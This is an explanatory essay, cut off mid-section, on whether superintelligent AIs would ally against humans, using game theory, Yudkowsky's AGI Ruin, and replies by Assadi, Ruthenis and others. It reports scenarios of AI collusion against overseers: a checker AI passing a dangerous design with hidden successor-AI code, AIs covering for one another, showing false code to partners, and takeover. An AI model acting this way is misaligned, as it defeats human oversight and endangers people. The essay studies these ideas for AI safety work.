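# Would superintelligent AIs ally with one another, with humans, or with agents they have never met?

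## What does it mean for advanced AIs to form an alliance?

In an alliance, or coalition, two or more agents coordinate their actions against others or to the exclusion of others. States, firms and board game players all form alliances. Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether future AI systems would ally with one another, with some or all of humanity, or perhaps with nobody. Most of these researchers' tools come from game theory, the study of how the choices of several agents combine to produce outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes these as outcomes that none of the agents may have intended.

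A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy and persuasion. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, mention other definitions based on universal intelligence or transformative economic capability. No system yet meets the definition used here, so much of the debate relies on theory and on experiments with weaker models.

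An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers. Its utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers more. When an action could lead to several outcomes, the action's expected utility is the sum of those outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Saying that an AI "wants" something refers to this kind of ranking and implies nothing about feelings.

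Game theorists call such agents self-interested, meaning that each acts on its own view of which states of the world are good. The term does not imply that they wish others harm or care only about themselves, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*. An AI whose utility function counted only prevented malaria cases would be self-interested in this sense, and it could still fight another AI over a budget.

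A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. People usually worry about AI alliances because of misalignment, since an AI with exactly the same goals as people would have little reason to join anyone against them. But aligned AIs can also clash if each faithfully serves its own user and the users' interests diverge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point. Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing reservation systems that place phantom bookings for their users, while the restaurants' own AIs overbook in response. Every system does its job, but fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables.

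### One AI or several

A multipolar scenario is a future with several AIs of comparable power, none able to dominate the rest at once. It contrasts with a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. An AI could become a singleton if a technological breakthrough put it far ahead and it used that lead to stop others from catching up. A lead sufficient for complete world domination is commonly called a decisive strategic advantage (EA Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*).

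If a single AI reached that position, most questions about alliances would no longer arise, because it would have no rival to join or oppose and would not need human partners. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the problem in this case as very simple in a sense, since the outcome depends entirely on whether that one AI is aligned.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats it as a hard call whether a single AI would end up in control. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but that concept also covers a democratic world republic and even a universally enforced moral code, so his estimate is not a forecast that one AI will win. An alliance could also produce a singleton if several AIs merged, handing their resources to one successor that pursues an agreed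 mixture of their goals. In that case, the AIs would have to agree to ally before the single ruler could exist.

### Cooperation, collusion, alliance and shared goals

Four ideas often run together in this debate. Cooperation is the broadest. Agents cooperate when they coordinate so that each does better by its own lights than it would alone, as a buyer and a seller do. Nobody else need lose by it. (Trivedi and colleagues use the word for something larger, the process by which a whole society settles on one stable arrangement among the many possible.)

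Agents collude when they cooperate in ways that the people responsible for them do not want. Two AIs that share their conclusions are cooperating if their overseers asked for that, and colluding if the overseers were relying on each to check the other independently. The behaviour can be the same in both cases, so a monitor that looks only at behaviour will struggle to tell them apart. *Institutional AI* (2026), a survey of work on the subject, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation among the open problems. Agents can also collude without a secret agreement. Adaptive pricing algorithms can learn that high prices are profitable without anyone intending it. Hammond and colleagues report that after German gasoline stations began adopting such algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

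AIs form an alliance only when they coordinate against someone or to shut someone out. Two AIs that just trade computing time are cooperating, but they aren't allies. An alliance is not necessarily collusion, because people might well want two AIs to join forces against a third that had escaped control.

Sharing the same goals is neither necessary nor sufficient for an alliance. Britain and the Soviet Union fought on the same side from 1941 while wanting very different postwar worlds. Agents with a common goal can still fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, which have cars yield to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them yield to the left. Both models aimed to clear a path, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialized training. A superintelligence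 would presumably solve a problem like this by talking, so the experiment is more useful for clarifying what an alliance is than for predicting what superintelligent AIs would do.

A developer might run millions of copies of one AI system, and whether those copies share a goal depends on what the goal refers to. Hammond and colleagues distinguish identical preferences, as when two teammates win a prize together or not at all, from merely symmetric ones, as when two contestants both want a prize that only one can have. Two copies that both want a certain reef to survive have identical preferences, while two that each want their own user's account to grow have symmetric ones and are competitors. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts instances that all work toward the same end as "pieces of the same AI", and on that usage a million such copies are one party to any negotiation. Rivals with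 different goals start from a worse position, because they need something to trade and some reason to believe that the other side will deliver.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of that difficulty is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of a prosecutor who tempts two prisoners to testify against each other. For two AIs, cooperating might mean leaving the other's servers alone, and defecting might mean sabotaging them. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

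| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A gets more by defecting either way, and B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 when they could each have had 3. The same result follows from any payoffs where T > R > P > S. Here T (for "temptation") is what a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, who is left with S (for "sucker"). Each player gets R (for "reward") if both cooperate and P (for "punishment") if both defect.

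Knowing its own payoffs is enough to give each player a reason to defect, even if neither is malicious or misjudges the other. Letting one player move first does not help, because the second would still defect, and the first, expecting this, would defect too. Some decision theorists object to this reasoning when the players are near-copies. They argue that if A can expect B to make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1, so A should cooperate.

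For everyone else, the game has to change, and the best-studied change is repetition. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that each AI follows the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting now yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. In general, the condition is *p* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

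Repetition can sustain cooperation only under certain conditions. If both players know which round is the last, standard theory predicts that they will defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, though real people tend to cooperate until near the end. An open-ended game doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since a well-known theorem holds that stable outcomes exist with any level of mutual cooperation from none to total. The famous strategy Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is less reliable than its reputation suggests. It won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments but finished fourteenth of fifty in a later one with much the same set-up.

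This mechanism is much weaker in takeover scenarios. An AI that could win outright with a single strike would face no next round, so its *p* for that decision is close to zero, however many peaceful rounds came before.

Reputation extends the same logic to strangers. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes how concern for reputation can make it worthwhile to cooperate even with a partner one will probably never meet again, provided that the group has a norm for judging conduct and acts on those judgments. The norm protects only those whose treatment observers care about, so an AI could mistreat anyone else without harming its reputation.

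Enforcement changes the payoffs directly. A reliable fine of more than 2 points for defecting would make cooperation the better choice in both columns of the table. Courts and police provide this enforcement for people, and they are stronger than most of those they govern. Superintelligences would have trouble finding an enforcer that is stronger than they are and that they can trust.

### Zero-sum games, mixed motives and promises

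In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so two players have no reason to cooperate. In a mixed-motive game, their interests partly conflict and partly overlap. Dividing a territory is zero-sum, but a dispute over it becomes mixed-motive if war would be destructive, because both sides can then gain by avoiding it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a country, Strongland, with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. If the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting, war gives Strongland an expected 80 − 10 = 70 and Weakville 20 − 10 = 10. War destroys the remaining 20, so any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is better for both sides than fighting.

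Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, finds two main reasons why rational parties fight. Each side may have private information about its strength and resolve, along with a motive to bluff. Or a bargain may fail because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot credibly promise that it won't. This second reason is called the commitment problem.

Suppose, in the same example, that the territory yields nothing until next year, by which time Strongland's chance of winning a war will have risen from 80% to 95%. Strongland offers Weakville a fifth of the proceeds. But next year a war would be worth 5 − 10 = −5 to Weakville, so Strongland could keep everything and Weakville wouldn't fight. Weakville can work this out today, when a war is still worth 10 to it, so it fights now. Both would have preferred the split, and Strongland may have made the offer sincerely. Hammond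 and colleagues mention a historical parallel, the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia helped bring on the First World War because Russia had no credible way to promise restraint. The problem would be acute for AI systems that can grow quickly, unless they can also bind themselves in ways that states can't, such as by letting others read their code.

When three players divide a fixed total, two can gain by allying against the third, but a common opponent is not enough to create an alliance. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which three players each pick heads or tails and share a prize of 1. If all three match, each gets a third; if one differs, that player gets nothing and the other two get half each. Now suppose one player always picks heads. The other two would get half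 each if they both picked tails, but either one who switched to tails alone would get nothing, so they need to trust each other. When simple learning programs played the game, they settled on heads and a third each unless they had started with the allied strategy. Dilemmas of this general kind appeared in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games.

### Who might side with whom

With several superintelligences and humanity all in the picture, the possible line-ups are these:

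- The AIs ally with one another against humans, or simply make their arrangements without them.
- Some AIs side with humans against other AIs.
- Everyone competes with everyone, and no coalition lasts.
- AIs and humans cooperate generally, under shared rules or a settlement that all of them prefer to fighting.
- An AI acts on a bargain with agents it cannot observe or communicate with, such as minds too distant ever to exchange a signal, because of what it concludes they would do. This one is compatible with any of the others, and with a singleton.

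Alliances need not be permanent or cover every issue. AIs could side with humans against a common rival and oppose them afterwards, or cooperate on trade while competing over weapons.

Any forecast of AI alliances depends on assumptions about what the agents want, what they can verify about each other, and how power is distributed.

An AI's attitude to risk matters, as well as whether its goals match those of others. An AI whose utility is proportional to its resources values a 50% chance of controlling all resources as much as a guarantee of half of them. An AI that gets most of its utility from the first small share would much prefer the guarantee, so other AIs and humans can bargain with it more easily.

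Whether a bargain can hold depends on whether each party can verify the other's intentions. If AIs can check each other's intentions but people cannot check the AIs' intentions, deals among AIs become easier while deals with humans stay just as hard. Deals with humans could instead be easier if developers could inspect their systems' internals and rival AIs could not.

Whether an alliance is worth forming depends on how power is distributed. In the game of heads and tails, two players can always beat one. But if one party can beat the other two combined, those two may gain nothing by joining forces, and if either AI could defeat humanity alone, neither needs the other's help to do it. The distribution of power also changes over time. People own the data centers today, and an AI that depends on those people has reasons to deal with them that it might lose once it can run and repair the machines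 itself.

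## Why do some expect superintelligent AIs to ally with each other and leave humans out?

One proposal for controlling superintelligent AIs is to build several and have them monitor each other. Even if all of them are misaligned, they will probably have different goals, so a human overseer could reward whichever one exposes the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the research institute MIRI, rejected this plan in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI).

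In point 34 of the list, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different utility functions, plus humanity. He expects the twenty to cooperate with each other and not with humanity. He calls this a "natural and obvious equilibrium", roughly a situation in which no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In point 35, he argues that schemes for playing AIs off against each other stop working once the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent by then.

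### The paperclip checker

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs a nanosystem, machinery built at the scale of molecules. Its human overseers can't judge the design themselves, so they ask a second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check it. They are relying on the second AI not to share the first one's goal.

The designer can offer the checker a deal without knowing what it wants. It commits itself to sharing half the universe with any agent that checks its designs and lets them through. If the checker can examine the designer's reasoning and confirm that the commitment is real, it has a motive to pass the dangerous design. Yudkowsky offers a simpler version for readers who doubt that an AI could bind itself this way. In this version, the designer's blueprint contains hidden code for a new superintelligence that will divide the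 universe between the two AIs. A superhuman checker can read the code and see what it would do, but the overseers know only that the blueprint passed inspection.

If the overseers offer the checker little for exposing the plot, it may join even if it has little trust in the designer. Suppose they would give it 1% of the universe for exposing the plot. Joining would get it half the universe with probability *p*, the chance that the plan works and the designer keeps its word, and nothing otherwise. If the checker's utility is proportional to its resources, it should join whenever *p*/2 > 0.01, so a 3% chance is enough. If its utility grows with the square root of its resources, *p* must exceed about 14%. If the overseers could promise a quarter of the universe, even a checker with proportional utility would need *p* above one half.

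The two AIs in this story leave humans out because a human can't confirm that a superintelligence's commitment is genuine, and so can't safely rely on it. Humans also can't model a superintelligence well enough to predict what it will do. The AIs aren't fond of each other, and neither hates people. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis compares this to police separately questioning three suspects who haven't had a chance to agree on an alibi. Two of them know each other well enough to guess the same story. The third invents a different one and looks like the liar, even though the other two bore him no ill will.

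Researchers disagree about how much of this to believe. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records the views of eight people who worked on AI safety at the company. Point 35 was among the claims that divided them most. One respondent agreed because it was hard to imagine highly intelligent AIs playing any game that people intended, while another doubted that the point applied to AIs debating each other in front of a human judge. The only comment on point 34 was "Unclear". *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* criticizes much of the list but agrees with point 34. Its general objection is that Yudkowsky's argument relies too much on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful". That objection applies well to point 35, since "sufficiently intelligent" doesn't specify when the AIs would start acting as one.

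### The argument in four premises

The argument is easier to test in pieces:

1. Several superintelligences exist, with comparable power, and none of them cares about humans.
2. Each gets more of what it wants from a settlement that leaves humans out than from one that includes them.
3. The AIs can make bargains with each other, and trust them, in ways that humans can't join.
4. Humans have too little leverage to upset those bargains.

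If all four hold, the AIs have both the motive and the means to make deals among themselves that leave humans worse off. The conclusion follows only if the AIs can also agree on one of the many possible bargains, which the argument assumes.

### Several AIs, and none that cares

Whether there will be several AIs depends partly on how suddenly they improve. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes a possible future in which many AIs compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance, perhaps while rapidly growing in number by copying themselves. The obvious threat to this balance is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software so fast that one system becomes far more capable than the rest.

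In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), Guive Assadi gives an explosion in AI self-improvement only a 5–10% chance. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that *r* has recently exceeded 1 in AI. His estimate for an explosion is much lower because past progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, neither of which could grow much during a quick burst of self-improvement. He describes the underlying estimates as extremely noisy, so his 5–10% is best treated as an informed guess.

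The first premise requires that there be several AIs and, less obviously, that none with real bargaining power cares about people, even a little. Suppose one of the twenty AIs wants people to flourish and has as much bargaining power as each of the others. If the twenty split everything evenly, that AI gets a twentieth of the universe, which is far more than people would need to survive comfortably.

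A commenter on Ruthenis's essay raised the related objection that AIs partly aligned with humanity could form a coalition around that shared alignment. The thoroughly misaligned AIs might then have to ally in response, but they would have less to hold them together afterwards. The commenter compared them to the Axis powers, who would probably have turned on each other had they won. Ruthenis conceded that this argument was stronger than the one the essay had set out to refute.

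*Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky on the blog Bayesian Investor, considers whether humanity could get a good deal just by building many AIs that each approximate human values with random mistakes. With enough AIs, equal power and unrelated mistakes, the mistakes would cancel and the consensus would match what people want. The post calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect mostly unrelated mistakes. AIs trained by similar methods on similar data would presumably make similar mistakes, and shared mistakes would also make it easier for them to agree with each other.

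### Would leaving humans out pay?

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the idea that, at first glance, an AI with the power to take a person's property would do so if V − C > P, where V is the property's value to the AI, C is the cost of taking it, and P is the value to the AI of whatever the person might produce with it. Suppose a plot of land is worth 100 to an AI as a site for solar panels and costs 10 to seize. The AI would leave the land with a farmer only if the farmer might produce something worth at least 90 to it, and the farmer would lose this protection once a machine could do the farming. As AIs improve, P falls towards zero, and so does the part of C that comes from human resistance.

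The economist Robin Hanson hoped that law would keep C high. His *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) compares the far future to a country one might choose to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect his property. They don't need to share his values. If robots use the same laws to keep the peace with each other and with people, people could live well on what they own.

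There are two replies to Hanson. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI risk, argues in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge into one agent would have no reason to use laws among themselves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allow that AIs might need property rights but see no reason for those rights to cover humans. People never applied property law to the dodo, and until quite recently they often refused to apply it to people from other cultures.

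Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that robbed humans wouldn't look like a thief to other AIs, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer will rob his neighbours. AIs could scrupulously honour each other's claims while ignoring human ones. In their view, respecting human claims too would require every AI to keep up a "joint hallucination" in which slow and comparatively stupid primates control almost everything on Earth.

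Assadi has the best answer to the egg thief. He asks why the other forty-nine American states don't expropriate Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the explanation, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. An AI that watched others expropriate humanity would have similar reason to wonder whether it was next. In the formula, C includes the damage to every AI's confidence that its own holdings are safe.

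A rule that let Congress seize Alaska could be used against Hawaii the following year, but a rule for taking eggs threatens only hens, because everyone can see who it applies to. Assadi's argument protects humans only if they are more like Alaskans than hens, meaning that AIs would have trouble drawing a line that puts all humans on one side and all AIs safely on the other.

History suggests that such lines can hold for a long time. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced contracts and protected land titles among white people while treating enslaved people as property. A visible line and enough force to defend it were sufficient for slaveholders to invest heavily under that system for generations, without much fear that the law would soon allow others to enslave them.

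Assadi replies that a clean line between AIs and humans is only one possibility. If AIs of many different abilities develop within organisations that mix humans and AIs, the weakest may be closer in ability to people than to the strongest AIs, and they would have reason to worry about any rule that rewards superior ability. He points out that Amazon coordinates far better than an ice cream seller on a beach, who still keeps his property. The comparison depends on a state that protects both. AIs could also draw the line elsewhere and protect every agent that can verify others' commitments and make its own verifiable, a rule that might cover modest AIs but exclude humans.

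### Better verification, or just more meetings

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs might come to trust each other by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves to be easier to read, or jointly supervising the construction of a third AI to represent them both. People would struggle to help supervise such a project, even if an AI invited them to, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

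Assadi doubts that AIs would find this easy either. He writes that neural networks, the kind of system behind today's leading AIs, are opaque even to themselves and are more like brains than like software whose behaviour can be proved in advance. One party might hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. He also rejects the idea that rationality would let AIs coordinate perfectly, because private information and commitment problems would remain.

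*Cooperation with and between AGI's* adds that an AI might show its partners code that differs from the code it actually runs. Its author also expects AIs near human level to be fairly poor at this kind of cooperation, because evolution selected people heavily for understanding other people and nothing comparable has shaped AIs. Still, the author expects AIs to end up cooperating more with each other than with humans. The third premise requires only that AIs find humans worse partners than other AIs, even if they are mediocre at trusting each other.

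Ruthenis tries to make the case without relying on exotic verification. On this account, the outcome depends on bandwidth, meaning how much the parties can communicate and how often they can revise a deal. Strong parties negotiate with each other faster and more often than with weak ones, so they get more chances to adjust the terms in their own favour, while the weak lose out because they rarely take part.

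Ruthenis illustrates this with a tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead one nation's forces to resources and the other's into a trap, in return for protection. The nation that receives this sensible offer considers it seriously. But its envoys meet their rivals many times before they next meet the tribe, and they hint at the tribe's hostility to gain an advantage in some other dispute. The rivals grow suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the tribe's offer less valuable. Eventually the rivals work out the plan and make a better counter-offer, perhaps involving trade concessions that the tribe knows nothing about, and the two enemies share the spoils.

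An overseer who tries to win one AI's loyalty with rewards would be in the tribe's position. Ruthenis imagines humans offering an AI two extra paperclips for good work while it is bargaining with other AIs over star systems. The AI would like the paperclips, but they can't match what it might gain from the other AIs by covering for them.

Frequent communication doesn't guarantee a settlement, though. European governments exchanged many telegrams in July 1914 and went to war anyway. More meetings help when the parties haven't yet found an agreement that all of them would keep, but they help much less with a commitment problem. Ruthenis's argument is therefore a good reason to expect humans to do badly in any deal the AIs reach, but a weaker reason to expect the AIs to reach one.

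### The colonial record

At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, rival European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African government taking part, which is very close to Ruthenis's story. But a commenter on the essay objected that colonisers mostly competed with each other and often fought, while native peoples took one side or another. The commenter said the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably in part because of which colonisers they allied with. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had really gained from playing both sides.

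Weaker powers caught between two stronger ones sometimes gained, usually for as long as both needed something from them. In the first half of the eighteenth century, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, confederacy lay between French Canada and the British colonies. It stayed mostly neutral and drew gifts and trade from both, but its position weakened sharply after France gave up Canada in 1763. Siam did better, keeping its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their colonies to a shared border. In 1896 they agreed to keep their forces out of central Siam. Siam benefited from this agreement but had no part in negotiating it, and also lost outlying territory to both powers.

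The later history of the Cherokee is less encouraging. They adopted new farming methods and signed treaties with the United States, but Andrew Jackson's government still expelled them. Assadi considers the expulsion a mistake that harmed the Americans, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened later wars. He may be right, but the prospect of that harm didn't prevent the expulsion.

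Assadi also notes that conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule and until 1948. His clearest case of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where a far more powerful society arrived suddenly and found no authority to negotiate with. He infers that AIs would be more likely to expropriate people if a separate and extremely powerful AI society appeared all at once than if AIs developed within human institutions.

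The colonial analogy is imperfect, and some of the differences make an AI alliance against humans more likely while others make it less likely. AIs might be able to read each other's minds, which colonial powers couldn't, so their alliance might be more durable. Empires also used local people for labour, soldiers and knowledge of the land, while superintelligences with good robots might need none of that. But AIs that start out inside human companies, under human law, would share far more with people than a fleet arriving from abroad shared with the locals.

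### A city governed by mice

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the lack of human leverage with a city that legally belongs to mice. These are ordinary mice, which make the city's big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They own most of the property, and the law requires the human residents to obey them. The mice have no way to enforce their rights, so one can predict with some confidence that the humans will end up with nearly all the power, even without knowing when the arrangement would collapse or what constitution would replace it.

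The example persuasively shows that formal ownership is worth little if the owner can neither defend the property nor find anyone who will. But people, unlike mice, can read contracts, make threats and make promises. Assadi borrows a point from the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, if anyone could explain the job to them. People and AIs can already communicate, so they don't face that barrier to trade.

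*Cooperation with and between AGI's* looks at weaker parties that fall between mice and equals. Cats have no property rights, yet they get people to feed them, pet them and pay for their medical care. But people also coordinate to neuter cats, and cats can't influence that decision. The Amish, a Christian group who live in small communities and avoid much modern technology, negotiate lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue, since their communities expel members who start lawsuits. A group with little power obtained better terms by making itself easy to trust, which humans can't do with superintelligences, according to the third premise. The post's author thinks people may well retain some negotiating power but admits to being quite nervous about it.

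The argument depends more on the fourth premise than Yudkowsky's picture of twenty cooperating AIs suggests. If people had no leverage, even superintelligences that distrusted each other could take what they wanted from humans and then fight over it. If people had a great deal of leverage, even a united group of AIs would have to bargain with them. The AIs' ability to trust each other matters most between these extremes, when humans could defeat the other AIs with one AI's help but not alone. That AI would have to decide which side was offering it more and which offer to believe.

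## With two rival AIs and humanity, which two would side together?

The smallest case has three players: two superintelligences with different goals, A and B, and humanity, H. Suppose that any two can defeat the third, and that the winners divide everything worth having, counted as one unit, while the loser gets nothing. Treating humanity as a single player overstates how united people are, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

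### A game with no stable division

Suppose the two AIs, A and B, agree to take half each. Humanity, left with nothing, can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4, so both gain. A now has nothing, so it offers humanity an even split, which is better for humanity than 0.4. B, now left out, offers A 0.6. A and B are allied again, but B now gets 0.4 instead of half, and humanity has a reason to make another offer. Equal shares for all three aren't stable either, because any two players could drop the third and take half each.

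Game theorists describe this with a concept called the core. The core contains every division that no group of players could improve on, for all of its members, by breaking away and acting on its own. Write *a*, *b* and *h* for the three shares. A division is in the core only if each pair already receives at least the 1 that it could win by itself:

*a* + *b* ≥ 1, *a* + *h* ≥ 1, *b* + *h* ≥ 1

Each share appears twice in these conditions, so adding them up gives 2(*a* + *b* + *h*) ≥ 3. The shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide, so the core is empty.

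John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, used a looser test in 1944. They looked for a set of divisions in which no division beats another, and every division outside the set is beaten by at least one inside it. The three divisions in which two players split everything evenly form such a set. Their test therefore predicts that some pair will form and share equally, but the payoffs alone don't determine which pair.

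An alliance can still form when the core is empty. Bargaining ends once two players have eliminated the third, because the third can no longer make a counter-offer. Whoever can make a deal and carry it out fastest has an advantage that is not included in the payoffs.

The outcome also depends on how much fighting destroys. If defeating the third player destroyed 40% of everything, a pair would win only 0.6. An equal three-way split already gives any pair 0.67, so nobody would gain by breaking it, and general peace would be stable. But some fights may destroy more than others. Two superintelligences might remove humanity and destroy almost nothing, while a war between them, with humans on one side, might destroy 60% of everything. A and B would then win 1 together, but either AI allied with humanity would win only 0.4, which the two allies would have to share. Every division in the core would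 leave humanity with nothing and give each AI between 0.4 and 0.6.

### What an offer is worth

An AI choosing between two partners would also consider how likely the alliance is to win and how likely the partner is to keep its word afterwards. Its expected share is those two probabilities multiplied by the share promised. Some invented numbers show how close the choice could be.

| A's partner | Chance of winning | Chance partner keeps its word | Share promised to A | A's expected share |
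|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Humans | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.432 |
| Humans, when they are weaker | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The other AI is the stronger partner here and the more reliable one, perhaps because the two can inspect each other's code. Humans make up for this by asking for less. A tenth of the universe would be more than enough for people, whereas a rival with open-ended goals wants half. That smaller demand is just enough to win A over in the second row but not in the third, where a more generous offer wouldn't help either. Even if humans promised A everything, its expected share would be only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With the other numbers fixed, humans would need to give A at least a 75% chance of winning to bring it over.

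B can respond to a good human offer by raising its own. The two AIs can expect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between them, so if B promises A 60%, A's expected share rises to 0.486. But B's share falls to 0.324, and humans can now win B over with the same offer they made to A, which is worth 0.432. No split of 0.81 can keep both AIs in the pact, because they would need 0.432 each, or 0.864 in total. When humans are weaker, each AI could expect only 0.27 from them, or 0.54 in total, so the AIs' pact holds easily.

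The calculation assumes that an AI gets nothing if it loses or its partner cheats, and that its utility is proportional to its share. An AI whose utility grows with the square root of its share would prefer to ally with the other AI even in the second row, where its expected utility would be about 0.57 with the other AI and 0.46 with humans. Humans dealing with such a cautious AI would gain more by making their promises more believable than by making them bigger.

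*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* argues that a misaligned AI will help other AIs take over only if it judges that this serves its interests better than cooperating with humans, so humans should commit to compensating AIs that side with humans. Such a commitment would raise both the share promised to the AI and the chance that humans deliver it.

The 0.6 in the table may be too low. If A and humanity defeated B, A would be the only superintelligence left, so it might not need humans to keep their word. It could take its 90% and the remaining tenth as well. That makes the alliance more attractive to A and much worse for people. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that A would honour the deal, humanity's expected share would be 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.008. People might still accept the alliance if they would otherwise get nothing.

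### Are rival AIs in a zero-sum game?

In 2022, members of the online forum LessWrong argued over whether two AIs with different goals would have anything to cooperate on. One commenter argued that two agents with long-term plans to rebuild the universe in very different ways are in a strictly zero-sum game, and that any pact between them would last only until one could overpower the other. On this view, each AI would see humans as just another player with different goals, so without further evidence, an AI was as likely to ally with humanity as with the other AI.

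The commenter was almost certainly jacob_cannell, who makes the same case under his own name in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*. He describes misaligned AIs as power-seeking agents with random long-term goals, so they are misaligned with each other too.

Another member, TekhneMakre, replied that this misused the term "zero-sum". In a true zero-sum game between two AIs, A's victory would be worth 1 to A and −1 to B, and B's victory the reverse. If humans switched both off, each would get 0. A coin flip between A and B for the universe would also be worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 to A, so A would have no reason to cooperate with B against the humans.

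An AI that wants only paperclips doesn't care whether a rival that wants staples wins or both AIs lose, because it gets no paperclips either way. If those outcomes are worth 0 to it and winning is worth 1, a coin flip between the AIs is worth 0.5, so both prefer the flip to letting humans shut them down. Each would take any chance of ruling the universe, even 1%, over the certainty that neither would.

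The first commenter answered that the humans in his model had no special power to turn the AIs off, but were a third contender in a contest that one of the three would eventually win outright. TekhneMakre objected that this changed the question, which had been about AIs facing a human threat. He added that some agents might not value the universe in proportion to how much of it they got, and that fighting could waste resources or kill everyone.

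TekhneMakre was right about the two AIs. The reply about three contenders doesn't support the original claim either, since any two players in the division game gain by cooperating even though the total is fixed. The first commenter had a stronger case in saying that nothing in the payoffs favours a pact between AIs. An argument for such a pact has to assume some difference between AIs and humans, such as in strength or in how well each can trust the others.

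His prediction that AI pacts would be temporary matters more than either side recognized. Suppose A and B ally, have a 90% chance of defeating humanity, and then fight each other for everything. If they are evenly matched, the pact is worth 0.45 to each, which is better than the 0.405 in the table. If B is weaker and has only a 20% chance of winning the final fight, the pact is worth 0.18 to B, so B should prefer almost any credible human offer, including the poor one in the table's last row. A temporary pact is therefore enough to unite evenly matched AIs against humanity, but a weaker AI needs a promise that will hold after the victory.

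### Why the weak might join forces

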